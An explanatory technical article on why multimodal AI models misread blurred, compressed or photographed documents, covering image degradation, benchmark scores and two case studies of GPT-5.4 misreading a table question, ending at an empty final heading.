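# Why multimodal AI models misread noisy and photographed documents

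## Background: how models read pages, and how pages get damaged

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal model, takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about documents, such as the total on a receipt, the notice period in a contract or the year in which a table shows the steepest fall. The document is often a scan, screenshot or phone photo, in which part of the page can be blurred, distorted or covered. A VLM can then misread a single word or digit, reason correctly from the misreading and give a wrong answer that seems plausible.

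### From image to answer

Most open VLMs share a design with three parts, which Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, set out formally. An image encoder, a neural network that has already learned from a large stock of pictures, computes one vector for each small area of the image. A connector, often a small network itself, converts each of these vectors into the format of the language model's own word vectors. The results are visual tokens: each stands for a small area of the image. The user's question becomes a series of vectors too, and the language model receives both series as one sequence. It then writes the answer token by token, a token here being a word or a piece of one. With Z for the visual tokens, Q for the question and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer A, the probability of the whole answer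 is

p(A | Z, Q) = p(a₁ | Z, Q) × p(a₂ | a₁, Z, Q) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, Z, Q) × …

When a page shows "486.00", the language model receives vectors computed from the areas of the image where those shapes appear, not the characters themselves. No transcript of the page exists unless the model writes one. The size of the image areas relative to the print limits how much of each character the vectors can preserve.

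The formula also shows that each word depends on the question and the words already written, as well as on the image. It depends too on what the language model learned from text before it ever processed a page. After "payment due within 30", the model will give "days" a high probability whatever the pixels look like. This expectation of what a text will say, before the image is taken into account, is the language prior. It does no harm on a sharp page, where it usually agrees with the print. When the visual tokens carry little information about a digit, the model still has to assign a probability to every possible digit, and the prior has more influence on the result. Parikh and colleagues cite earlier research in which VLMs followed misleading text input over what the image showed. This is a related weakness, though those tests did not damage the image.

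Training does not obviously correct for this. Developers usually train the connector first on pairs of images and texts, then train the connector and the language model together on questions with example answers, typically leaving the encoder unchanged. At both stages the training signal comes only from the text of the answer, so nothing directly rewards preserving in the visual tokens the stroke that separates a 3 from an 8. Parikh and colleagues make this point to motivate their own training method, but their description of standard training holds regardless. Some models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, learned from images and text jointly from the start, so the division into encoder, connector and language model only approximates how they work.

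### Transcribing first

The older way to answer questions about a page is to run optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the text in an image into machine-readable characters, and give only the transcript to a language model. A person can check the transcript, but it lacks anything the OCR step did not record, such as the height of a bar in a chart.

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, built two pipelines of this kind with the OCR system PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and compared them with the same language models reading the images directly. On undamaged documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material, GPT-5.1 answered 60.6 percent of questions correctly from the image and 52.9 percent from the transcript. On charts, geometry diagrams and tables, the figures were 49.7 and 26.4 percent. Gemini-3-Flash, with its reasoning mode on, lost about 14 points on the first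 group and 21 on the second when it used the transcript instead of the image. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that, because they tested only one OCR system, some of the gap may be due to that system rather than to transcribing first.

The two approaches are no longer clearly separate. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is itself a small VLM. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 systems that convert page images into structured text. Some find the regions of a page first and then recognize each one, others convert the whole page to markup in a single pass, and 26 are general VLMs. OCR is best understood as a task that either a dedicated program or a VLM can perform.

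### Decisive details

Suppose an office worker photographs a screen showing an invoice with three charges (toner at 486.00, paper at 436.00, delivery at 510.00) and, above it, the question "Which charge is the highest, excluding delivery?" The correct answer is toner. If the model misreads "excluding" as "including", it will answer delivery. If it reads the question correctly but misreads 436.00 as 496.00, it will answer paper. But it could misread characters in the invoice number, the supplier's address and the tax code and still answer correctly.

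A decisive detail is a word or digit whose loss changes the answer, such as "excluding" or the 3 in 436.00. Decisive details make up a tiny share of the page, so the number of wrong characters on the page is a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly. In many tests, the model receives the question as ordinary text, so only the page can be damaged. *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about tables, also includes tests that put the question and table in one image, where damage can affect the wording of the question as easily as the numbers.

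### What damage does to print

Most common kinds of damage can be described briefly in terms of the clean image, x, and the damaged image, y, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). They differ in whether they remove fine detail, cover it or move it.

Blur removes fine detail by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. This operation is called convolution and is written as y = k ∗ x, where x is the original image, y is the blurred image, and the kernel k is the small grid of weights. An out-of-focus lens corresponds to a round kernel, and a moving hand to a line in the direction of movement. Once the kernel is wider than the gap in a character, the gap fills in, and a 3 starts to resemble an 8. In *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, Urbanski and Peters (2025) blurred letter-size pages at 300 dots per inch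 with radii from one to seven pixels, and found that at seven the text was practically illegible to people as well.

Downsampling stores the page with fewer pixels by merging several old pixels into each new one. Enlarging the image afterwards restores its size but not the lost detail in the strokes. JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the weight c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q, giving q × round(c/q). The steps are usually coarsest for the finest patterns, which make the edges of letters sharp. At low quality settings, the edges soften and faint ripples surround the characters. Messaging services compress pictures again when people forward them, so the real-world images in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* include screenshots that went through social media.

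Noise obscures detail with random variation. Gaussian noise changes each pixel value x to y = x + n, where n is drawn separately for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Cameras produce similar noise in dim light. Cheng and colleagues used σ values of 15, 25 and 35. A reader or a network can often recover a stroke beneath the noise because the random values partly cancel over neighboring pixels.

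Moiré is the pattern of wavy bands that appears when someone photographs a screen. The screen and the camera's sensor are both grids of pixels, and when two fine grids with slightly different spacings overlap, they produce a much coarser wave. Its frequency is |f₁ − f₂|, where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of the grids. Software imitates moiré by laying a sine wave over the page. Uneven light multiplies the page's brightness rather than adding to it, so y = g × x, where the factor g changes gradually from one side of the page to the other. A shadow lowers the contrast between ink and paper, and light strong enough to turn pixels pure white erases whatever was printed there. Glare, stains and watermarks also cover print, sometimes completely.

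Rotation and perspective move it. A rotation by an angle θ sends the point (u, v) to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ), and every character keeps its shape and size. Perspective distortion comes from holding the camera at an angle:

u′ = (au + bv + c) / (gu + hv + 1),  v′ = (du + ev + f) / (gu + hv + 1)

The letters a to h are constants set by the camera's position. The denominator varies across the page, so the far edge shrinks. Characters there occupy fewer pixels, so perspective removes some detail as well as moving it. In a table, both kinds of movement can also make it harder to tell which row a number belongs to.

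Cheng and colleagues ran a pilot with six VLMs, 100 questions and 18 kinds of damage, adjusting the strength of each kind so that the damaged images were equally far from the originals on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. Pixelation, a crude form of downsampling, reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 46 percent relative to clean images. The reductions were 29 percent for motion blur, 27 for defocus blur, 14 for slight rotation, 12 for Gaussian noise and only 5 for moiré. At the same visual distance, removing detail did more harm than covering or moving it, but this is only a loose pattern. Simulated snow, which covers print with flakes, reduced accuracy by 22 percent, and an elastic warp, which bends characters by moving neighboring strokes by different amounts, reduced it by 31 percent. Urbanski and Peters tested older models on images of exam questions and likewise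 found that noise combined with darkening did less harm than blur or perspective distortion. Neither result shows how often each kind of damage occurs in practice, and 100 questions are too few to rank kinds of damage with similar effects.

All of this is ordinary damage, which occurs regardless of which model reads the page. An adversarial image, by contrast, contains a small change that someone computed to make a particular model fail.

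### From object photographs to documents

Researchers studied degraded text long before VLMs existed. Urbanski and Peters cite 1999 work on OCR quality for degraded text and a 2007 survey on how to model damaged document images. The parameters already included noise, resolution, rotation and blur.

The tests that shaped today's benchmarks came from research on recognizing objects in photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) took the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The result, ImageNet-C, gave the field a common way to measure a network's errors on clean images and then on the 75 corrupted versions, without training it on the corruptions. It also gave early evidence that networks could improve on clean images without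 becoming noticeably more resistant to damage. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, two image classifiers of successive generations, the error rate on clean photographs fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent, but the newer networks did not lose noticeably less accuracy when the images were corrupted.

Tests of VLMs reused much of ImageNet-C, at first with questions about everyday scenes. A blurred photograph of a dog keeps its label, but blur in a document can make a model read a 3 as an 8, and nothing in the output marks the number as approximate. Cheng and colleagues call such mistakes discrete symbolic errors, and give them as the reason tests on object photographs cannot replace tests on documents.

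Tests on documents soon followed. Urbanski and Peters made 22 versions of each of 720 questions from American university admission exams. Cheng and colleagues assembled 812 questions and kept five kinds of damage from their pilot, including snow, but noted that they were not trying to imitate real-world damage. Other tests came closer to real-world damage. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* pairs 1,475 clean pages with both software-damaged and physically recaptured versions. Yang and colleagues rendered 3,000 table questions in ten visual forms, one of which imitates a phone photo.

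### Two ways of asking

Scores in these tests depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. With direct output, the model gives only its answer; TableVista tells it to provide the final answer and no explanation. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning first. Yang and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking followed by a marked final answer, and also switched on the built-in reasoning mode in models that have one.

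In the formula above, chain of thought adds many tokens before the answer, and each new token depends on the ones before it. The model can write down two numbers, compare them and then use the result, whereas under direct output it has to do all of this before the first word. Averaged over all ten visual forms, GPT-5.4 rose from 72.1 percent correct with direct output to 95.6 percent with chain of thought, and four other models gained between 31.8 and 44.8 points. A low score under direct output therefore reflects both reading errors and calculation errors. Chain of thought removes many of the calculation errors and leaves a written record in which a misread word or digit may be visible.

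## Two documented failures: a missed "largest" and 11.8 read as 15.8

Yang and colleagues published two examples of errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when they released the TableVista benchmark in May 2026. In one, the model extracts every number it needs but answers as if the question did not contain the word "largest". In the other, it reads 11.8 as 15.8 and picks the wrong row of a table. Both errors happened on simulated photos, and GPT-5.4 answered both questions correctly from clean input. Two examples cannot show how common such errors are, but the benchmark also gives scores for 29 models with and without camera effects.

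### How TableVista works

Yang and colleagues took about 100,000 candidates from 14 public datasets of questions about tables, labeled them by table layout, amount of information and number of reasoning steps, and kept 3,000 that combined varied layouts with demanding reasoning. They reworded 2,264 of these, partly so that models could not repeat answers from their training data, and wrote new multi-step questions for the other 736. Twelve graduate students in technical subjects did the labeling and writing, with AI help. The selection makes the test harder than most everyday use. With direct output on clean tables, GPT-5.4 answered 93.6 percent of the easy questions correctly and 47.0 percent of the hard ones.

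Each question comes in ten versions. Four show a clean table in different styles: a web page (Web), a typeset paper (LaTeX), a spreadsheet (Excel) and a customized design. Four more alter the table image. The Noise version adds low-level noise to the image, Structural Noise interferes with the layout, Partial cuts the table into separate blocks, and Missing masks cells that the answer does not require. In all eight, the model receives the question as ordinary text alongside the image.

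The remaining two versions put the question and the table into a single image. Screenshot is a clean rendering of the page, and Photo is a simulated photo of it with moiré bands and perspective distortion. The prompt for both is only an instruction to read the question from the image and answer it.

A model's wrong answer on a damaged image is informative only if a person could still have answered the question. Yang and colleagues repeatedly inspected 100 images per version and adjusted the rendering settings until 97.2 percent were answerable. They then checked all 30,000 images by hand and regenerated 912 in which the alterations had destroyed information needed to answer. Two annotators also independently reviewed 300 of the questions in all their versions, and six needed minor corrections. These checks make it unlikely that people would have found "largest" or 11.8 illegible in the images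 that GPT-5.4 misread.

A program first compared the model's answer with the reference answer. If they did not match exactly, a second model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the difference mattered. Its instructions were to accept "713 thousand shares" for "713", but not 20 for 2. An answer that names the correct sector plus a second one is harder to judge because it contains the reference answer. GPT-5-mini should reject it, since the instructions allow extra material only if it is valid supplementary information. Accepting it would hide the kind of error that comes from missing the word "largest".

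### The missing "largest"

The first question is about a table that shows how much of each economic sector was under domestic and foreign control at the start and end of a period. Answering it requires finding the sector whose foreign-controlled share fell the most, among those whose domestic-controlled share rose by at least 10 percentage points.

Given clean input, GPT-5.4 found two sectors that met the condition. The domestic share rose from 44 to 56 in Scale-based and from 37 to 54 in Product-differentiated. The model then compared the foreign shares, which fell 12 points in Scale-based (from 56 to 44) and 17 points in Product-differentiated (from 63 to 46). It correctly answered Product-differentiated, which had the larger fall.

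On the simulated photo, the model extracted the same eight numbers and found the same two sectors. It confirmed that the foreign share had fallen in both, then stopped and answered "Scale-based and Product-differentiated".

Yang and colleagues attribute this to damage at the top of the image, which made part of the question unreadable to the model. Without "largest", they argue, the model only has to filter the sectors and verify a decrease, not pick the maximum, and its answer fits that shorter task.

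In each sector, the domestic and foreign shares add up to 100, so a rise of at least 10 points in one means an equal fall in the other. Without "largest", the second half of the question therefore excludes nothing, a detail the paper does not discuss. A person who had missed the word might have found the question odd and looked again, but nothing in GPT-5.4's written reasoning (its trace) indicates that it did.

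### Unread or unused?

GPT-5.4's answer suggests that it did not see "largest". Its trace never quotes the question, so the model may instead have read the word in the image and failed to act on it. The error may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's default sampling settings, under which the same input can produce different outputs, so a single pair of runs cannot show that the damage caused the error.

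Models sometimes read words that they then fail to use. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) gave models only the passage needed to answer each question and compared their answers from the original text, from a clean image of it, and from their own transcript of the image. Shi counted a passage as recognized if a second transcript, which the model made separately, contained the correct answer word for word. With characters 15 pixels high, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 84 percent of the passages. On those, it answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly from the original text and 66.4 percent from its own transcript, but only 55.7 percent from the image. Most of its wrong answers were other names or facts from the same passage rather than garbled strings.

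On a subset of 90 questions, the difference between transcript and image was smaller in recent commercial models, at 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and zero for Gemini 4. Shi attributes this to the models reasoning before they answer, because they tend to copy the relevant words into their reasoning first. GPT-5.4's trace is consistent with that explanation but does not confirm it. The model wrote down all eight numbers and used them correctly, but it never wrote down the question.

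Shi supplied the question as text and put only the evidence in the image. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, came closer to the "largest" case by rendering whole math problems, including the question, as images. On 500 problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5 percent from text, 70.9 percent from the image and 76.4 percent from its own transcript of the image. They also report that 92.36 percent of its wrong answers from images came on problems it had transcribed correctly.

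That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed about 24 percent of the problems when it received them as text, so most of its errors reflect hard mathematics. Transcription errors also mattered. The model failed 11 of the 16 problems it mistranscribed, compared with 133 of the 484 it transcribed correctly. There is better evidence that the model can read a problem correctly without using what it read, since it scored 5.5 points higher when it worked from its own transcript instead of the image.

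Alternatively, the image may have made the model reason less thoroughly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models are far less likely to write step-by-step reasoning when they receive the same content as an image rather than as text. GPT-5.4 did write out steps on the simulated photo, but it left out the comparison. All of this work used undamaged images, so it shows that the alternatives to Yang and colleagues' explanation are realistic, but not which one applies to GPT-5.4.

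A direct test would give GPT-5.4 the same simulated photo several times and ask it to transcribe the question. If the transcriptions regularly omitted or replaced "largest", that would strongly support their explanation. If they regularly included it, the model had probably read the word but failed to use it, though a model may recover more of a sentence when asked to copy it than when reading it to answer a question.

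The test for misreading should check the decisive word rather than the overall quality of the transcript. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) compares how models use the same passage as text and as an image. It rules out misreading with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If a model copied a 30-word question and left out only "largest", it would still score about 98 percent.

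Another test would be to supply the question as text and leave the table as damaged as before. If GPT-5.4 still named both sectors, a misread question could not be the cause. If it named only Product-differentiated, the fault would lie in how the model handled the question as an image. That result would not show whether the model had failed to read "largest" or had read it but not used it, because ordinary text would fix either problem, so the two tests are most useful together.

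The undamaged Screenshot version is a necessary control. Yang and colleagues describe the successful run only as having clean input, which could mean the model received the question as text. If GPT-5.4 also named both sectors from the Screenshot image, moving the question into the image would be enough to cause the error, without any camera effects. None of this requires new data, since Yang and colleagues have released the text of every question and the images of its ten versions.

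### 11.8 read as 15.8

The second case leaves less to infer, because the wrong number appears in the trace. The table gives the predicted probability of an outcome for men and women in 1941 and 1946, under low and high unemployment, and the decrease between the two years. These are its values for high unemployment:

| | 1941 (%) | 1946 (%) | Decrease (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
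| Women | 34.7 | 11.8 | 22.9 |

The task is to find the decrease under high unemployment for the sex with the lower predicted probability in 1946. Given a clean rendering, GPT-5.4 compared 15.2 with 11.8, chose women and correctly answered 22.9.

On the simulated photo, the model again found the right columns, but wrote that the 1946 values were about 15.2 for men and 15.8 for women. Since 15.2 is lower, it chose men, looked up the decrease in the men's row and answered 16.3, which it read correctly from the right column. Its only error was reading the second digit of 11.8 as a 5, and five of the nine possible wrong digits in that position would have reversed the comparison.

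The table also contained the numbers needed to catch the misreading. The women's decrease should equal the 1941 value minus the 1946 value, and 34.7 minus 11.8 is 22.9, the decrease printed in the table. With the misread 15.8, the result would be 18.9. GPT-5.4 didn't need to do this subtraction, because the table already listed the decreases, and its trace shows no attempt at it. In the trace, an approximation sign appears before the misread value, but also before 15.2, which is correct.

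Yang and colleagues suggest that the nearby 15.2 biased the model toward reading a similar number in the row below. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Changing the men's value to, say, 13.2 and rendering the photo again would show whether the model still misread the women's value as 15.8. The error could also have occurred while the model was writing its answer, if the "15.2" it had just produced made another number beginning with 15 more likely. Asking only for the women's value would help tell these explanations apart.

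### What the camera effects cost

The following scores from Yang and colleagues, in percent correct, are for direct output:

| Model | Web | Noise | Screenshot | Photo | Photo minus Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 67.3 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.8 | 49.5 | 42.0 | 37.7 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.5 | 51.1 | 57.4 | 54.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.4 | 49.2 | 55.1 | 53.5 | −1.6 |
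| Gemma-4-31B | 55.2 | 54.3 | 42.2 | 44.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 45.9 | 43.2 | 29.4 | 20.7 | −8.7 |

GPT-5.4 scores 6.3 points lower on Photo, a simulated photo, than on Web, a clean table. Photo puts the question in the image instead of in text, and it adds moiré and perspective distortion. Screenshot also puts the question in the image but has no camera effects, and GPT-5.4 scores 4.2 points lower on it than on Web. Screenshot and Photo show the same page and come with the same prompt, so the camera effects are the only systematic difference between them. They account for the remaining 2.1 points, a net loss of 63 questions out of 3,000, if that loss exceeds chance variation.

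Comparing Web with Photo is even more misleading for other models. Qwen3.5-27B loses 1.6 points from Screenshot to Photo, when the camera effects are added, but it scores 3.1 points higher on Photo than on Web because it does better when the question is in the image. Gemma-4-31B loses 11.0 points from Web to Photo, but the camera effects can't explain any of that loss because its score rises when they are added.

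Font and character size also affect how much accuracy a model loses when it reads text from an image. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares questions supplied as text with the same questions shown as images. On knowledge questions with no other picture, accuracy was 15.2 points lower on average when the question was shown as an image, but large characters and standard fonts removed most of the gap. A different font size in TableVista's combined pages could therefore change the difference between Web and Photo, even with the same camera effects.

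Comparing Web with Noise is also fair, because the model receives the question as text in both. GPT-5.4 lost 2.8 points from Web to Noise, slightly more than it lost to the camera effects. These losses do not show whether noise or photography is more harmful, because they depend on how strong Yang and colleagues made each kind of damage, and the noise did not affect the question.

TableVista has no version in which camera effects damage the table but the question is given as text. Such a version would show how much of the loss on photos comes from damaged questions. Camera effects could not have hidden the word "largest" from GPT-5.4 in that version, but the model could still have misread 11.8.

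Most of the other models also did somewhat worse on Photo than on Screenshot. Five older models from the LLaVA family scored below 4 percent on both, so they had little accuracy to lose. Of the other 24 models, 21 lost accuracy and three gained, with a median loss of 1.6 points. Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost the most, falling from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, or almost a third of its correct answers. Gemma-4-31B, from the same family, rose from 42.2 to 44.2 percent. Yang and colleagues ran both Gemma models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of each token. A second run on the same images would give somewhat different scores, so the 31B model's gain doesn't show that moiré helps it.

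### Scores with written reasoning

Models that did worse than GPT-5.4 with direct output gained even more from chain of thought. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 49.4 to 91.5 percent, Gemma-4-31B from 54.3 to 86.1, and Qwen3.5-27B from 51.4 to 96.2, slightly above GPT-5.4's 95.6. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 43.8 to 86.0, but its two scores come from separately trained variants, one for direct answers and one for reasoning. Yang and colleagues conclude that direct output fails more because of calculation than perception.

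That is convincing for the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't show that written reasoning removes the loss of accuracy on photos. The scores cover all ten versions together, and Yang and colleagues give no separate chain-of-thought scores for Photo. With an average of 95.6 percent, GPT-5.4 could have scored 95 percent on Photo, or as low as 56 percent if it made no errors on the other nine versions. A drop of 2.1 points on Photo alone would lower the average by only 0.2 points.

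The two cases point to a limit on what reasoning can repair. In both traces, the steps are clear and valid for the question or number as the model read it, but writing out the comparison does not correct 15.8 to 11.8.

### The audit of 100 errors

Yang and colleagues also sorted 100 randomly chosen errors from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B by cause. They attributed 54 percent to table understanding (32 percent to spatial alignment and 22 percent to parsing the table's structure), 29 percent to reasoning and calculation, 12 percent to visual perception, and only 4 percent to text recognition alone. They take this as confirmation that the main difficulty is keeping track of the table's layout rather than basic perception.

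GPT-5.4 scored 84.8 percent on Missing, 11.2 points more than on Web, which suggests that finding the right cells among many is a large part of the task. However, masking also gives the model a hint, since any cell it can still see is more likely to matter. When a question involved several tables, GPT-5.4's accuracy with direct output was only 61.3 percent.

The digit case, however, is a text recognition error by any ordinary definition, though they present it as a spatial alignment failure. They write that "row alignment remains intact" and that the error began with a confusion between digits, so GPT-5.4 found the right cell but misread the number in it. If the 32 percent includes other such cases, the 4 percent figure is too low, and the published categories do not show by how much.

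Even if every error were categorized correctly, the 4 percent would be weak evidence about photographs. Errors on Photo make up roughly 12 percent of GPT-5.4's direct-output errors and 10 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's. A random draw of 100 errors across all ten versions would therefore include only about a dozen from simulated photos, and most of the rest would come from images with no camera damage. Also, with only four cases in 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent.

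It also matters which prompt produced the errors, but Yang and colleagues do not specify this in their account of the audit. With direct output, the people sorting the errors would often have had to guess the cause from a wrong answer. With chain of thought, they could have looked for the misread value in the trace, as in the digit case, but they would have been sorting only the small share of errors that remained, and these may have different causes from the errors that written reasoning prevents.

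An audit of wrong answers also misses every misreading that doesn't change the answer. *Do You See Me* (2025), a visual perception benchmark, reports a manual check of the reasoning written by an older model, Claude Sonnet-3.5. The check found visual perception errors in 29.0 percent of the responses with a correct final answer. The images were not damaged documents, so the percentage does not apply to TableVista, but it shows that misreadings can be considerably more common than the wrong answers they cause.

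Testing reading and reasoning separately is a more reliable way to sort errors. The benchmark in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) does this for math problems. For each problem, the model answers simple questions about what the image shows, and separately tries to solve the problem from a text description. An error counts as perception if the model fails only the image questions, and as reasoning if it fails only the text version. If it passes both but fails the original problem, the error counts as a third type, a failure to combine perception and reasoning.

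For the digit case, this would mean asking GPT-5.4 for the women's 1946 value from the simulated photo, then giving it the table as text. If it repeated 15.8 but solved the text version, the case would count as a perception error, wherever the cell was in the table. The "largest" case could count as either a perception error or a failure to combine, depending on whether GPT-5.4 included the word when it transcribed the question.

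## How small characters are lost between the pixels and the model

A model can misread a digit because of a failure at any of several stages, and the wrong answer does not show which one. The camera may have blurred the digit, the service that runs the model may have shrunk the image until the digit's strokes merged, the encoder may have dropped it, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it. Developers publish their rules for shrinking images, and researchers have measured some of what happens afterwards, so it is possible to trace a digit through most of these stages.

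### From the camera frame to visual tokens

A 12-megapixel phone photo measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Images with more visual tokens take more compute to process, so most services set a limit and shrink any image that exceeds it. Reducing the long side from 4,000 to about 1,270 pixels merges roughly ten old pixels into each new one.

Claude models use one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* as of November 2026. An image of width w and height h therefore uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens per image. Older models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The token limit usually decides the final size, as an example in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* shows. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures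 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, which is within the older models' pixel limit. But it would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels.

OpenAI measures image size in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. According to its guide in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's default setting keeps ordinary photos at full size and rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches, while its "high" setting shrinks images to 2,500 patches. For GPT-5.4, the model that missed "largest", the default limits were 2,500 patches and 2,048 pixels on either side. The annotators who checked TableVista's images for legibility presumably viewed them at full size. If an image exceeded GPT-5.4's limits and Yang and colleagues kept the default, the model received a smaller copy than the annotators had approved.

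Google limits the number of tokens used for each image but does not publish how many pixels each token covers. Gemini 3 and 4 models use up to 1,120 tokens per image by default, with other settings from 280 to 2,240, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide of October 2026. For PDF pages, Google recommends 560 because using more rarely improves text recognition in standard documents. That advice does not apply to photos, because at that setting the model also receives any text stored in the PDF file.

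Among the services tested in *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), the host of the open model Qwen3.8-27B had the highest automatic limit on image size. It shrinks an image only when the image needs more than 16,384 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

After resizing, the encoder cuts the image into a regular grid of patches. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which traces small text through the open model Qwen3.5-4B, gives the dimensions for that model family. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 brightness values across the three color channels. The patches' vectors exchange information over the encoder's many layers. The connector then joins each two-by-two group of patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 brightness values. The grid isn't aligned with the text, so depending on how the page sits in the frame, a digit can fall inside one patch or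 be split among four, and the encoder then has to combine the pieces.

### A 7-point digit in a phone photo

If a service shrinks an image of an A4 page to 1,568 pixels on its long side, the 11.7-inch page has about 134 pixels per inch. A digit in 10-point type is typically 7 points high, which is 7/72 of an inch, or 13 pixels. If the image is a photo and the page fills only 60 percent of its length, the digit is about 8 pixels tall and 5 wide.

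Each token covers a 28-by-28-pixel patch, or 784 pixels, and this digit occupies about 40 of them. At normal line spacing, the token also covers roughly four more characters on the same line and five on the next. One vector therefore has to encode the identities of about ten characters, although neighboring vectors can carry some of the same information.

The real limits can make the digit even smaller. On an older Claude model, the token limit reduces the clean A4 page to 1,307 pixels and the digit to 11. The following heights are for a 12-megapixel photo in which the page fills 60 percent of the length, based on the image sizes that Vohra and Xu list for each service. The Gemini heights use Vohra and Xu's estimate of how much Gemini shrinks the image.

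| Model and setting | Long side received (pixels) | Digit height (pixels) | Side of one token (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, before 4.7 | 1,270 | 6 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 1,824 | 9 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 2,212 | 11 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 | about 11 | about 60 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 | 20 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 4,000 | 20 | 32 |

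The same digit in the same photo reaches some models three times as tall as it reaches others, and its height differs by a factor of two between OpenAI's two settings. Test results that identify only the model therefore omit the digit's height, which can determine whether the model could have read it.

Blur shrinks along with the image. A smear 13 pixels long in the camera's 4,000-pixel frame is 5 pixels long in a 1,568-pixel copy. Mild blur does little harm when a service shrinks the photo heavily, because the shrinking would have removed the same fine detail anyway. It does more harm when the model receives the full frame.

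### The strokes that tell digits apart

An 8 has two short strokes on the left that a 3 doesn't have, and they close its openings. A 6 differs from a 5 mainly by one such stroke, at the lower left. A 7 has a bar across the top where a 1 has a small flag or nothing. When a digit is eight pixels tall, each of these strokes is about one pixel thick, and the openings are about two and a half pixels high.

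The lower-left stroke of the 6 is then about 1 pixel wide and 2.5 pixels tall. On a sharp page it is black where the 5 has white paper, a difference of 255 brightness levels. The simplest blur kernel is a square of w by w equal weights. For a stroke a pixels wide and b pixels tall, the largest difference that remains is

D = 255 × min(a, w) × min(b, w) / w²

D falls to about 71 levels with w = 3 and to about 26 with w = 5. The second figure is close to the random variation in a single pixel under Gaussian noise with σ = 25, one of the strengths that Cheng and colleagues used. Blur and noise are therefore worse together than either is alone. The blur spreads the ink of the extra stroke so thinly that it looks like an uneven patch of paper. The same calculation applies to each of the two strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3. The bar of a 7 is longer and stays visible under slightly more blur,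 but eventually it too becomes a gray smudge on top of a dark stem, much like the flag of a 1.

A 1 and a 5 differ by far more ink than the characters in any of these pairs, so lost strokes alone are a poor explanation for why GPT-5.4 read 11.8 as 15.8, especially since TableVista's simulated photos use moiré and perspective distortion rather than blur.

### Headings survive, and damage can stay on one line

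Characters three times as tall have strokes three times as thick. Under the same five-pixel blur, the stroke that separates a 5 from a 6 keeps 60 percent of its contrast, or 153 levels, instead of 10 percent. A heading can therefore stay legible when the smaller figures below it are not.

The layout of a table depends on even larger shapes. The white gap between two columns may be 30 pixels wide, and a ruled line runs for hundreds of pixels, so an encoder can detect it from many patches. Blurred numbers still form gray blocks in their rows and columns. A model can use these shapes and the larger labels to find the cell for women in 1946 and still misread the number in it.

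Changes in resolution also affect the recognition of some visual properties more than others. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked models to identify the font, size and color of text at several resolutions. At a quarter of the original resolution, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash named the color correctly more than 97 percent of the time, but their answers about font size were no better than chance. GPT-5.2 also fell to chance on font size when the image was enlarged to double the resolution, so missing detail can't be the whole explanation. The models may judge font size most accurately at the resolutions common in their training data.

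Damage is often local as well. In the example's resized photo, a reflection 25 pixels high would cover about two lines of print and leave the rest of the page untouched. When a camera focuses on the middle of a curled page, only the corners of the page are blurred. Since each visual token draws mainly on its own area of the image, most tokens outside the damaged area stay nearly the same. The model can then transcribe 40 lines correctly and misread the one that contains the key detail.

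### How tall text has to be

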